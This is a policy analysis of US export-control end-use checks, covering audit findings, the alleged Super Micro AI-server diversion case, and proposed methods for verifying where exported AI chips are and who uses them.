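The auditors do not explain the remaining 67 cases. Nomination is discretionary, and BIS may have had good reasons not to list some of these parties. It may also have put some of them on the Entity List instead, and the auditors did not count those listings. BIS told the auditors it had added more than 815 parties in Russia, Belarus and other countries to the Entity List for aiding Russia's war. The 9 percent figure therefore covers only one of the possible consequences.

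All eight listings followed checks from fiscal 2023, the year BIS introduced its deadlines for blocked checks. The auditors do not link the listings to the deadlines, but the new policy may have made specialists more willing to nominate companies.

BIS followed up more consistently on unfavorable checks. Specialists had opened an investigative lead for 31 of the 38, and BIS officials agreed that they should have opened one for the other seven. A company where an officer found signs of a violation therefore had about an 82 percent chance of a preliminary inquiry, while a company that could not be verified had about a 9 percent chance of a public listing. The two consequences are different, and a lead may come to nothing, but a company with a violation to hide would have had little reason to fear an unverified rating.

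The outcomes of the investigations are mostly unknown. BIS opened 290 cases related to exports to Russia or Belarus in the two years and had closed only seven. Because a case generally takes four to five years, the auditors dropped their plan to assess how well BIS prosecuted violations.

### Unfinished checks in China and Hong Kong

BIS left 99 verifications in China and Hong Kong open for months or years, and for 23 of them nobody had made the visit. The goods in those 23 cases were worth about $1.75 million. At BIS's request, the auditors removed the descriptions of the goods from the public version of their report.

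When the auditors pointed out the 23 missed visits, BIS flagged the Chinese companies for additional scrutiny before any future US exports. This may be a sensible precaution, but it is backward as a duty to explain, because BIS made future trade harder for companies it had failed to question.

In the other 76 cases, the paperwork stalled. Specialists are supposed to send a favorable result to their supervisor within 10 days and an unfavorable or unverified one within five. Half of the 76 had been open for more than a year, and eight for two years or more. Because of the delays, specialists had not added the Chinese parties to the watch list in 13 cases and had not opened an investigative lead in five. BIS took these steps after the audit. The auditors do not say how many of the 76 visits failed, so the share of failed visits that BIS had neglected is unknown.

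### How much trade the checks cover

In fiscal 2024, BIS selected 174 of 1,786,369 exports to China and Hong Kong for a post-shipment verification:

174 / 1,786,369 ≈ 0.0097 percent, or about one in 10,300

Over all five years, the rate was 642 out of 9.35 million, or about one in 14,600. The auditors describe coverage as "less than 1 percent", which is accurate, but the 2024 rate was far lower, at about 0.01 percent.

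The share of all exports that BIS checks understates how closely it watches risky ones. In its reply to the Russia audit, BIS pointed out that most US exports are outside its jurisdiction and that many others, such as farm products, do not need a national-security check. Specialists also try to select suspicious shipments for checks, and BIS learns something about a company's other purchases when it visits.

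The size of the correction depends on how many exports are risky, which neither BIS nor the auditors estimate. As an illustration, if 1 percent of the exports to China and Hong Kong in 2024 were risky and BIS had aimed all 174 verifications at them, it would have selected about one in 103 of the risky exports. If 0.1 percent were risky, it would have selected about one in 10.

This makes a great difference to a company that diverts goods repeatedly. If BIS chose at random from all exports, a company that received 50 shipments in a year would have about a 0.5 percent chance of having at least one selected. If BIS selected one shipment in 103, the chance would be about 39 percent. Both calculations assume that BIS picks each shipment independently and visits everyone it selects. The second assumption is too optimistic, given the 23 missed visits.

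### BIS's reply to the auditors

BIS accepted four of the six recommendations in the Russia audit. It agreed to write down how specialists should choose and carry out checks, train the specialists, look for risky shipments more systematically, and require supervisors to confirm the follow-up before they close a case.

BIS rejected a recommended study of the cost of replacing manual work with automated tools, because it was already working on such tools "pending available funding". The auditors decided that this work met the purpose of their recommendation and counted the recommendation as implemented. That seems lenient, because BIS had not said when the funding would arrive.

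The more important dispute was over how many checks are enough. The auditors asked BIS to assess how many high-risk shipments it should select. BIS refused, arguing that the number depends on the administration's priorities and on whether officers can get access, and that a fixed target would push them to rush. A quota could have that effect, but the auditors had asked for an assessment, not a quota, and they noted that BIS already sets targets for checks in its annual performance plan. Without some estimate of how many shipments are risky, BIS cannot tell whether 174 verifications is nearly enough or far too few.

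BIS accepted both recommendations in the China audit, which call for routine monitoring of open verifications and regular reports to the head of export enforcement. It objected to the finding that it had "not taken adequate action" to enforce controls on China, arguing that end-use checks are only one part of its enforcement. That is a fair objection to the wording, but it does not rebut the evidence about the checks. BIS also attributed the weaknesses to the previous administration.

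The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Lack of Defined Processes and Procedures Impede Efforts to Monitor End-Use Check* (2020), which covered fiscal 2015 to 2017, had already described many of the same faults. The auditors found 27 checks that were still open even though their results had been recorded, including two that BIS had opened in fiscal 2012 for exports from 2010 and 2011. The government generally has five years to bring an export case, so it might have been too late to act on any violation in those two.

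Teams that traveled from the United States were also slow to report. They submitted only 10 of 39 trip reports within the 30-day deadline, and specialists entered the checks from seven trips more than a year late. BIS responded to the 2020 audit by writing guides for its staff. The auditors read those guides for the 2026 report and found instructions for entering data but little help with choosing shipments.

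### Staff, software and money

BIS blames some of its difficulties on a lack of resources, with some justification. In a 2025 review of Commerce Department workforce planning, GAO reported that BIS's funding roughly doubled between fiscal 2013 and 2024, or rose by 52 percent after inflation. But of the 182 positions BIS gained, 104 went to a new office that protects American communications and technology supply chains, which is separate work from controlling exports. Export Enforcement grew by 44 percent, from 171 positions.

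The number of end-use checks rose by a similar amount, from 1,033 in fiscal 2013 to 1,509 in fiscal 2023, and has risen further since. More checks produce more reports to rate and more parties to follow up on.

The specialists' main tool is a case system that BIS built to track investigations. It cannot combine data from different sources, suggest shipments to check, or import a shipment's details from the export records. Some new specialists lack the clearance to search certain export databases, so they work from spreadsheets that colleagues prepare. BIS asked for $3.5 million in its 2025 budget request to begin modernizing its technology more broadly. It told the China auditors that it planned to replace its systems, including the case system, rather than add automatic reminders to the case system.

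More money would not fix everything, since a specialist does not need new software to add a name to a watch list, and a supervisor could ask whether it was there before closing the case. GAO also found that BIS had no long-term workforce plan, having last made a bureau-wide one in 2016, so it could not show how many people it needed. About 9 percent of its funded positions were vacant at the end of fiscal 2024. Miller & Chevalier report significant staff turnover since then, while BIS says it is greatly expanding its enforcement staff in 2026.

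Relying on other agencies' staff can also create a conflict of interest. GAO warned that employees of the International Trade Administration, which promotes American exports, might introduce a firearms distributor to US sellers and later have to conduct an end-use check on it. An unfavorable result could restrict trade they had helped arrange, and neither agency had guidance on keeping the two duties separate.

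### The State Department's checks on arms exports

The State Department runs a similar but much smaller program, called Blue Lantern, for exports of weapons and other defense articles. According to *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements*, a summary of the department's annual report by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, State began checks on more than 390 export authorizations or applications in fiscal 2025. It closed more than 350 cases and rated 27 percent of them unfavorable. The firm's summary for the previous year, *Defense Export Checks Find Continued Problems*, put the share at more than a third.

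Arms buyers have a much higher rate of unfavorable checks than the companies in the Russia audit, where BIS rated under 6 percent of checks unfavorable, but much of the difference arises because State and BIS classify failed checks differently. State's most common reason for an unfavorable rating in 2025 was a refusal to cooperate, with 55 cases. In 20 cases it could not confirm an order or the receipt of goods, and in nine it could not confirm that the foreign party existed. BIS would normally rate such checks unverified. State's unfavorable rate is therefore more comparable to the rate of all failed checks in the Russia audit, which was almost 20 percent. Even that comparison is rough, because each department selects the transactions that worry it.

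State's summaries give more detail on causes than BIS's annual report does, but they also show that a failed check proves little. In fiscal 2022, State closed 226 checks and rated 67 unfavorable, according to Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *Blue Lantern End Use Monitoring Report*. State documented three unauthorized re-exports or transfers and no actual or potential diversion. It referred seven of the 67 cases, about 10 percent, to its compliance office.

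The other cases could still have consequences. State can deny a license application, return it without a decision, remove a party from a license, or add the party to its own watch list. That list had about 295,000 entries in fiscal 2025, and State has shared it with BIS since fiscal 2020. Many of these actions take effect during licensing, when State can withhold approval without accusing anyone of a violation. BIS makes nearly all its checks after shipment, often on goods that needed no license, so it has to take a separate step to affect the company's next purchase, and its staff often missed that step.

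The State Department also has trouble following up. GAO found that it needed better ways to investigate foreign partners' misuse of American weapons and better records of past violations. As of February 2025, the Defense Department was tracking more than 150 possible violations, which involved arms supplied to foreign partners rather than Blue Lantern cases.

### The 2025 reporting law

In August 2025, Congress amended the Export Control Reform Act to require more information about end-use checks, but only on some companies. Under the *Maintaining American Superiority by Improving Export Control Transparency Act* (2025), the Secretary of Commerce must send two congressional committees an annual report with the date, location and result of each check covered, along with details of license applications. The first report was due by August 19, 2026, subject to funding.

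The law covers companies on the Entity List or the Military End-User List that are in countries under a US arms embargo, such as China. It does not cover companies on the Unverified List, or companies that failed a check and were never listed. The committees will therefore learn about checks on companies that already face heavy restrictions, but they cannot learn from the reports how often a failed check leads to a listing. The law also does not require the reports to include what BIS did after each check.

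The public will learn even less, because the law keeps the check results confidential and exempts only the aggregate statistics on license applications and similar requests. Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress* (2025) notes that the committees could already request all this information. They now receive it without having to ask, which may lead to more regular questions about BIS's work.

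The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) annual report for fiscal 2025 gives the number of end-use checks but not their ratings. It lists one revision of the Unverified List between January 20 and September 30, 2025, an April rule that added 18 parties. Without the ratings, an outsider cannot tell whether those 18 were most of the companies BIS had failed to verify or a small fraction of them.

### Whether the checks deter anyone

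Auditors with access to the files can easily count missed follow-ups, but deterrence is harder to measure because it consists of diversions that never happened. The Russia auditors concluded that BIS has "no real ability to measure" how much its checks improve compliance overall.

BIS told the auditors that the failure rate of the Russia-related checks showed the checks were effective. The rate does suggest that specialists can find questionable companies, but it doesn't measure deterrence. A program that was very good at deterring diversion might have a lower failure rate, because fewer companies would be diverting goods.

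BIS's annual report also connects stronger enforcement with "restoring the power of deterrence". BIS imposed about $108 million in civil penalties in fiscal 2025, but $95 million came from one American seller, Cadence Design Systems. Its investigations led to 65 criminal convictions, including that of a man who conspired to distribute heroin and fentanyl, in a case involving drones sent to Mexico. Large penalties may well frighten American exporters, but they are weak evidence that a foreign distributor fears failing an end-use check.

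Deterrence also depends on what companies believe, and they may not know how often BIS fails to follow up. A distributor sees the names on the Unverified List and hears about the suppliers those companies lost. Until the auditors published their figures, it could not see the much larger number of failed checks that led to no listing. The threat of being listed may have deterred companies more than BIS's record justified, and the audits could weaken that threat unless BIS follows up more often.

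BIS could learn more by choosing some of its checks at random from the shipments that meet its definition of high risk. If 10 out of 100 such checks failed, the failure rate among all those shipments would probably be between about 5 and 18 percent. Repeating this each year would show whether the rate was falling, which the present figures cannot show because specialists keep changing what they look for. A fall could mean that companies had stopped diverting goods, or just that they had learned to keep more convincing papers.

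## Applying the checks to AI chips

Companies install advanced AI chips by the thousand to train and run AI models. Since 2022 the United States has tried to keep the best of them out of China. Public documents describe only one end-use check on such chips in any detail, and prosecutors allege that people working with the buyer faked what the inspecting officer saw.

### What the public record shows

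The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) annual report for fiscal 2025 does not break down end-use checks by type of goods, so outsiders can't tell whether ten or several hundred of them involved AI chips. The public version of the Inspector General's China audit doesn't show this either, because it omits what the 23 unvisited shipments contained.

The one well-documented check took place in Southeast Asia in December 2025. It became public through *United States v. Liaw*, a criminal case against three people linked to Super Micro Computer, a Californian maker of AI servers. BIS may have made many other checks on chips that went smoothly and were never made public.

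No entry on the Unverified List appears to be officially connected to AI chips. The annual report does not link the year's revision of the list to chips. Since the entries give no reasons, some companies may nevertheless be on it because an officer could not find their chips. Even for Yangtze Memory, the memory-chip maker, BIS never said which goods it had wanted to check.

The government's visible actions against chip diversion have been license requirements, penalties and prosecutions. In early October 2026, for example, prosecutors charged a California man with sending $300 million of AI servers to China (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*).

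### Why chips are hard to account for

Chips often pass through several companies before anyone uses them. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes the sales channels of Nvidia, the leading maker. Some customers buy directly from Nvidia, some from server builders such as Dell or Super Micro, and others from resellers, which get their stock from a few large distributors. The resellers are mostly small firms scattered around the world, and each one in a chain adds another set of invoices that an export control officer would need.

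Responsibility also weakens along the chain. Nvidia and the server builders are not liable for what happens after a resale unless they have "knowledge" that the reseller intends to divert the chips. They must ask questions when they see warning signs, and may not avoid that knowledge by refusing to look. The foreign resellers are also liable under the EAR, but following their records through several countries requires each government's cooperation.

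The goods are also small for their price. A large machine tool may be bolted to a factory floor, while two people can wheel a server onto a truck. Suppose a server with eight advanced chips costs $300,000. A data center that bought 1,000 of them and lost track of 1 percent would be missing only ten servers, worth $3 million in total.

Chips also move for legitimate reasons, such as when operators shift servers between data centers or return faulty parts. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing center, where staff physically replaced about 0.45 percent a year, or nine in every 2,000. A data center that cannot present nine of its 2,000 chips may have diverted them, or may have replaced them during a year of normal operation.

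Good inventory records would distinguish these cases, but the ordinary record-keeping rules do not require inventory logs. BIS requires them, along with reports twice a year, from data centers with a special approval called Data Center Validated End User status. Any other data center could keep every record the EAR require and still be unable to tell an officer which rack a given chip is in.

Even cooperative governments have trouble tracking the goods. In March 2025 the United States asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips entering the country, Fortune (2025) reported. The Malaysian trade minister, Zafrul Aziz, said that Washington wanted servers to reach their intended data centers and not "suddenly move to another ship". At the time, Singapore was investigating where a group of servers had ended up after being shipped from Singapore to Malaysia, according to the Taipei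 Times (2025).

### What the Unverified List adds for chips

The UVL statement covers only goods that need no license, and advanced AI chips already need one if they are going to China or to a Chinese company's subsidiary in any other country. The subsidiary requirement took effect in November 2023, and BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (May 2026) restated it. Putting such a buyer on the Unverified List would add little, since BIS already reviews its purchases.

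The list was more useful in places like Malaysia, where until November 2026 a locally owned company could in practice buy advanced chips without a license. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have set up worldwide licensing, but BIS never enforced it. If an officer had visited a Malaysian buyer and failed to find its chips, listing the buyer would have required it to sign a UVL statement before its next delivery, and so to accept checks on the chips it already had.

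That is a mild condition for goods of this value. A listed company could have signed the form and received $100 million of chips, and a company that planned to divert them would hardly hesitate to sign. The list probably matters more as a warning to sellers, and Avellar and Grunewald include it among the lists exporters should screen customers against.

### The November 2026 license requirement

On November 19, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began requiring a license for advanced AI chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. In the rule, BIS described all five countries as having a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. The requirement does not apply when the buyer or its ultimate parent company is headquartered in the United States. This exemption depends on reports from whoever exports or transfers the chips, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's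 guide to the rule, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

The table shows how the rule changed the role of the Unverified List. It omits a separate control on remote access, which can require a license in any country.

| Buyer of advanced AI chips | Before November 19, 2026 | Since then | UVL statement needed now if BIS lists the buyer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company in China | License | License | No |
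| Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia | License | License | No |
| Malaysian-owned company in Malaysia | No license in practice | License | No |
| American company's subsidiary in Malaysia | No license in practice | No license, subject to reporting | Yes |
| Japanese-owned company in Japan | No license in practice | No license | Yes |

The Malaysian-owned company now has to explain itself before the sale. Before the chips leave the United States, it must persuade BIS that it will really use them, and BIS can refuse without finding fault or attach conditions to its approval. This gives BIS more leverage than visiting a warehouse a year later, but it burdens every buyer in the five countries, including the many that would never have diverted anything.

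The exemption for American companies makes practical sense because the government can subpoena an American parent company and collect fines from its assets, while it may be unable to do either with a foreign buyer. But American ownership doesn't guarantee honesty. The first defendant in the Super Micro case co-founded an American company and sat on its board.

Smugglers may also respond by moving to a sixth country. The rule lets the Secretary of Commerce add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser, but BIS would first have to notice that the trade had moved. Until then, the Unverified List would again be one of the few restrictions BIS could place on a suspicious buyer there.

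The rule also puts pressure on governments. BIS says it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and may respond with import restrictions, new license requirements for chips or a lower standing in the US export-control system. It may also put foreign people and companies involved in evasion on the Entity List or temporarily ban exports to them. Malaysia was asked in 2025 to track chips and now faces a possible penalty if it does too little. The rule's summary does not explain how BIS would distinguish a government that tolerates smuggling from one that tries to stop it and fails. That distinction could matter a great deal for Singapore, which was investigating suspect shipments more than a year before the rule named it.

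### The allegations in the Super Micro case

The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* announced the charges in March 2026. The defendants are Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, the co-founder; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in the company's Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". The account below is the prosecution's.

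Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang arranged for a Southeast Asian company, which the indictment calls Company-1, to order servers as though for its own use. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States and sent them to Taiwan, and from there they went to Company-1. A shipping firm then repackaged them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China, though nobody involved had a license for this. Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. At least $510 million worth went to China in a few weeks of April and May 2025 alone.

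The size of the orders worried Super Micro's own compliance staff, who put shipments on hold and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment. The indictment alleges that Chang helped control what auditors could see, arranged for a "friendly" auditor, and helped produce false leases that made it look as if Company-1 had enough data-center space for everything it was buying.

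For an audit in August 2025, the defendants allegedly filled Company-1's storage sites with thousands of "dummy" servers, non-working replicas of the real ones. Some of the replicas were used again in December, when the Commerce Department came for a post-shipment verification. Before the visit, Sun and another broker allegedly unboxed them, used a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers, and repacked them in Super Micro's boxes. Surveillance cameras in the warehouse recorded the work.

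Sun made false statements to the Commerce officer during the inspection, according to the indictment as reported in AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Avellar and Grunewald, citing the same indictment, report that one defendant posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm.

Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026, to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice. A judge will sentence him in September 2027. His plea does not prove the case against the others. Constantin reported on October 10 that Liaw had pleaded not guilty and Chang had not appeared in court. Super Micro is not a defendant and has said that its current senior leaders did not know about the scheme.

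### When a satisfactory account is false

If the allegations are true, Company-1 showed the officer nearly everything that officers look for in an end-use check: a warehouse at the right address, boxes from the right manufacturer, serial numbers that would match the seller's records, and someone to answer questions. It would have made a better impression than an honest distributor with disorganized records.

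The Justice Department did not disclose in its announcement how BIS rated the check or whether the officer already had doubts. BIS helped lead the investigation that produced the charges three months later, so the officer may not have been fooled. But if the allegations are true, the only flaw in the evidence was that someone had fabricated it, and a supervisor who read only a short trip report could not have discovered that.

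Forgery makes both possible results of a check less informative. In the earlier invented example, 20 of the 100 diverters and 1,710 of the 1,900 honest companies passed the check, so about 1 percent of the companies that passed were diverters:

20 / (20 + 1,710) ≈ 0.012

Now suppose that diverters get much better at faking evidence, so that only 20 percent of them fail. Among the companies that pass, the share of diverters rises to about 4.5 percent:

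80 / (80 + 1,710) ≈ 0.045

Five percent of all the companies are diverters, and passing the check now barely lowers the chance that a company is one. A failed check is also weaker evidence than before, because only 20 of the 210 companies that fail are diverters, down from 80 of 270. The restrictions that follow a failed check would then fall mostly on honest companies with poor records.

The high price of AI chips encourages this kind of forgery. A smuggler who expects to sell a server for hundreds of thousands of dollars can afford to build a convincing copy of its case, but the same effort would make little sense for a $1,800 box of power supplies.

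One defense is to check whether the buyer's whole story is plausible, as well as whether each item is present. Avellar and Grunewald point out that even without a list of serial numbers, an inspector can visit a site that is supposed to hold a very large number of chips and find that it could not house them. A buyer with $2.5 billion of servers should have buildings with the power and cooling to run them. The alleged false leases suggest that the conspirators expected somebody to ask about the buildings. An officer could have visited them or asked the local electricity company whether it supplied them.

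### Checking where the chips are

Avellar and Grunewald rate several methods that BIS, exporters or independent auditors could put in place within about a year. They consider three kinds of adversary: well-resourced buyers with links to a state, businesses that hide behind shell companies, and brokers that exist mainly to smuggle. A "high" rating means that a method is hard for all three kinds of adversary to evade, and "medium" means that a sophisticated adversary could get around it. Avellar and Grunewald based the ratings on their own judgment, not on tests.

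| Method | How it works | Effectiveness | Intrusion on the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | An inspector compares the chips and their serial numbers with the records | High | Invasive |
| Fixed video cameras | An inspector watches the site through installed cameras | Medium | Relatively invasive, during setup only |
| Directed video tour | Staff carry a camera wherever an auditor tells them to | Medium | Relatively invasive |
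| Random return request | The owner has to send in a particular chip at short notice | High | Relatively invasive |
| Delay-based check | Servers at known places time how long a chip takes to reply | High | Not invasive |

After the Super Micro allegations, a rating of "high" seems generous for on-site inspections, at least those that rely on serial numbers. Avellar and Grunewald take the case into account and recommend that inspectors check the staff they meet against names submitted in advance, look for tampering on labels, and make sure that the equipment works. For the strongest confirmation, the inspector can switch on a chip and verify its identity using a secret key unique to that chip. A replica has no such key, so it would fail this check even if it carried a real chip's label.

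An inspector doesn't need to switch on every chip. If a tenth of the servers in a large warehouse are fakes, a random sample of 20 has about an 88 percent chance of including at least one:

1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 0.88

If nearly all of the servers are fakes, as prosecutors allege here, checking the first or second would probably be enough to find one. But the inspector has to choose the sample, and the site needs enough power to run the servers the inspector picks. The larger problem is labor, because BIS has few officers and a careful visit takes a long time. Avellar and Grunewald would reserve on-site inspections for risky exports and for cases where another method has found something odd.

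Video is cheaper but easier to fake. AI can now generate live video of a server room that does not exist. Proposed safeguards include cameras with cryptographic identity certificates, pairs of cameras that film each other, and unexpected instructions to staff, such as holding up a code the auditor has just chosen.

These safeguards establish that the picture is real but not that the servers are, since a certified camera would have sent a genuine picture of the alleged replicas. To catch them, the auditor would need to direct staff to open a server or start it up on camera, and would still have to trust the staff handling it.

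The delay-based method works differently, because it uses a physical limit. A trusted server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with its secret key. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers in a millisecond. If the reply arrives after t milliseconds, the signal has had time to cover at most 200 × t kilometers in both directions together, so the chip can be no farther away than:

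d = 200 × t / 2 = 100 × t kilometers

A chip that answers a landmark in Singapore within 4 milliseconds is within about 400 kilometers of it. Shenzhen is roughly 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 26 milliseconds to answer. A forged invoice cannot change this result as long as the key is still inside the chip and nobody has tampered with the landmark.

A slow reply is much weaker evidence of where the chip is. The chip may be in China, but the network may also be busy or the message may have taken a long route. The owner then has a delay to explain, and Avellar and Grunewald suggest that it should trigger a video or on-site inspection. The delay gives the inspector a specific reason to ask questions, which inspectors often lack in end-use checks.

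Owners can also try to cheat the measurement. Deliberately slowing the replies hides where a chip is, but also prevents it from proving that it is nearby. If the inspector allows for ordinary network delays when estimating distance, an owner may use a fast private cable to make a distant chip seem closer, though no closer than the physical limit on signal speed allows. More landmarks near the risky locations would leave less room for this deception. A smuggler who took over a landmark could falsify the timing directly.

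The most serious gap is that a chip can reply only once it is installed and connected to a network, so the method cannot detect diversion while chips are being shipped or stored in a warehouse. According to prosecutors, Company-1's servers went in boxes from Taiwan to Southeast Asia and then to China, so they would have sent no signal on the way. That silence would have been suspicious only if BIS had set a deadline for Company-1 to connect the servers.

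Such a deadline would work well with a duty to explain. A buyer whose chips had not reported within, say, 90 days of delivery would have to show that the chips were still in storage or had broken down. An honest company with a construction delay could prove this fairly easily by switching on a few of the chips, while a company holding 1,000 replicas could not.

The cost would be low for trade of this size. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the software work would cost under $1 million and the network of landmarks $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Engineers have built a basic version for Nvidia's H100 chip, and Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing its own, reportedly starting with its newer Blackwell chips.

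Random return requests would cover some of what the other methods miss. BIS would choose a chip by its serial number, and the owner would have to send it to a nearby US embassy or other official site within 24 to 48 hours. Staff there would check it and send it back. The short deadline makes it harder to bring a chip back from China in time, although a flight from Shenzhen to Kuala Lumpur takes only a few hours. The proposal therefore includes requiring a well-known courier, which would create a record of where the parcel was sent from. BIS would first need a registry of who owns which chip, which it does not have.

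Who carries out these checks may matter as much as how they work. Avellar and Grunewald expect officially accredited private auditors to do much of the work that BIS lacks the staff to do, but no accreditation system exists yet. The alleged "friendly" auditor in the Super Micro case shows the danger of letting the people under inspection influence who inspects them. BIS could reduce that danger by assigning the auditors itself and repeating a few of their visits.

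Congress may make location verification compulsory for exported advanced chips. The Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill, would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require it. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill unanimously in March 2026, and Avellar and Grunewald still described it as a proposal in their September paper. The bill calls for "feasible and appropriate" techniques and does not prescribe the delay-based method. It would also leave open what should happen to an owner whose chip fails the test, unless Congress or BIS settled that separately.

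### A chip in the right place with the wrong user

Even a perfect location check shows only where a chip is, not who is using it. A company in Shanghai can rent computing power from a data center in Malaysia and send its work there over the internet. Every serial number would match and every reply would arrive in time, even though the chips were training a model for a customer that could not have bought them.

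For years, Chinese customers could mostly use these chips remotely without breaking the law. BIS issued an opinion in 2009 that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the EAR, and reaffirmed it in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS could still restrict some arrangements, for instance through license conditions or if Americans knowingly helped to train models for weapons of mass destruction. But an officer who found a Chinese customer's work running on a rack of chips had not necessarily found a violation.

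The November 2026 rule changed this for large customers. BIS (2026) described the rule's purpose as bringing the rules on remote access closer to those on physical shipments. A seller now needs a license if it knows the chips will go into a data center, anywhere in the world, that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. BIS decides on applications case by case and exempts commercial recommender systems, such as the software that suggests products in an online shop.

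"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's operations per second with the number of bits each operation handles. By Nvidia's published specifications, an H100 rates at about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS adds together the capacity of "linked" data centers, which share work over a network as though they were one facility. An operator therefore cannot avoid the rule by splitting a customer's chips between two linked buildings.

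The duty also continues after the sale. If a data center begins to serve a large Chinese customer two years after buying its chips, its owner or operator then needs a license, even if they had no part in the original export. A data center that was already serving such customers when the rule appeared has 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license or face "future export restrictions".

An invented example shows how little an ordinary visit would reveal. A data center in Johor has 2,000 H100s and rents 900 of them to a start-up in Singapore. Those 900 have a combined rating of about 14.2 million, which is over the threshold. An export control officer counts the chips, switches on a sample and finds nothing missing. But a company in Shenzhen owns the start-up through two holding companies and a relative of the founder. Whether the arrangement needs a license depends on that ownership,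 which the officer cannot learn by inspecting the server room.

The operator may not know either. The November rule requires data centers to look carefully into who directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* similarly concluded from the May 2026 BIS guidance that sellers have to find out where a buyer's ultimate parent is headquartered, as well as where the buyer is. Avellar and Grunewald rate thorough customer screening as medium because it relies on company records that may be incomplete or out of date. They rate checking whether a customer's business fits its declared use as low, since a front company can claim a business that needs a lot of computing.

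To see what the chips have done, an auditor needs the operator's records. Avellar and Grunewald propose audits of the logs and bills that show how much computing each customer received. They calculate it as:

total operations = peak operations per second × share of the peak in use × seconds of use × number of chips

If the start-up used its 900 chips for 30 days at 40 percent of a peak of about 10^15 operations per second, the total would be:

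10^15 × 0.4 × 2,592,000 × 900 ≈ 9 × 10^23 operations

An auditor can compare this figure with the hours on the customer's bill and with the electricity the chips consumed. If the operator billed for far less than its chips delivered, it would have to explain who used the rest.

The formula also shows a limit of the November rule: its threshold counts the capacity available to customers at one time, not the total work they do. 700 chips would have a combined rating of about 11.1 million, below the threshold, and the start-up could use them to do the same work in 39 days instead of 30. It could also rent 700 chips from each of three unrelated providers, unless their facilities were connected closely enough to count as linked. Avellar and Grunewald therefore think providers would need to share information about customers, as banks do to detect fraud. They rate these audits as medium and classify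 them as relatively invasive, since the records reveal a good deal about the business of the provider and its customers.

BIS could probably add an operator to the Unverified List if it can account for every chip but not for its users, because bona fides includes reliability about the end user. But none of the examples in section 744.15 covers this case. An operator that still had all its chips but declined to show a US official its customers' logs could fairly object that nobody had told it which logs to keep.

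### Customer screening under the January 2026 rule

BIS faces the same difficulty inside China, because it now considers some direct sales there. President Trump announced in December 2025 that the United States would allow the sale of certain chips to approved Chinese customers, and BIS changed its licensing policy on January 13, 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*). BIS now reviews applications for chips below new performance thresholds case by case instead of presuming denial, provided that the chips were already on sale in the United States (Morgan Lewis, *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China*, 2026).

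Approved chips can be in China legally, so BIS has to care about who uses them. One condition for approval, according to Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026), is that the exporter must require the final recipient to screen its own customers, so that unauthorized parties, especially companies on US lists and those with ties to foreign militaries, cannot use the chips remotely.

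BIS therefore relies on an American seller to impose the condition and on a Chinese company to carry it out. The Chinese company earns money from the customers it is supposed to turn away, and some of them may have more influence with its government than BIS does. To check whether the company screens its customers, a BIS officer needs China's Ministry of Commerce to arrange the visit and the company to open its customer files as well as its server room, and either could refuse.

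BIS has more leverage here than over a buyer that needs no license, because it can write the screening condition into the license and refuse the next application if the company cannot show that it complied. That threat works only while the company expects to need more American chips and believes BIS would approve them.

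## Whether the mechanism could serve an international AI agreement

An international agreement to limit AI would need a way to check whether its members were complying, and several researchers have proposed tracking the members' AI chips. Eventually, some chips would be missing from a count. The members would then face the same question BIS faces when a distributor cannot find a machine tool, except that the party with the missing goods would be a government.

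### Who has linked export checks to AI agreements

Avellar and Grunewald draw the most direct link between export enforcement and international agreements. They propose methods for BIS to find out where chips are and who uses them, and they expect that these methods could later help monitor international agreements. They see export enforcement as a chance to test the methods first.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) borrow more from BIS, proposing a licensing system built on agencies like it. Sellers would identify the chips, the recipient and any planned transfers. More officers would make end-use checks and compare their findings with the declared inventory. Penalties for diversion could include a ban on future shipments, and officials would verify that chips declared broken or obsolete by their owners had been scrapped.

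The main purpose of that system is to keep chips away from terrorists and small hostile states. To restrain great powers, Hendrycks and colleagues rely on deterrence, because each state would expect its rivals to sabotage an AI project that threatened to dominate them. They think the threat of sabotage would also give states the leverage to demand inspections.

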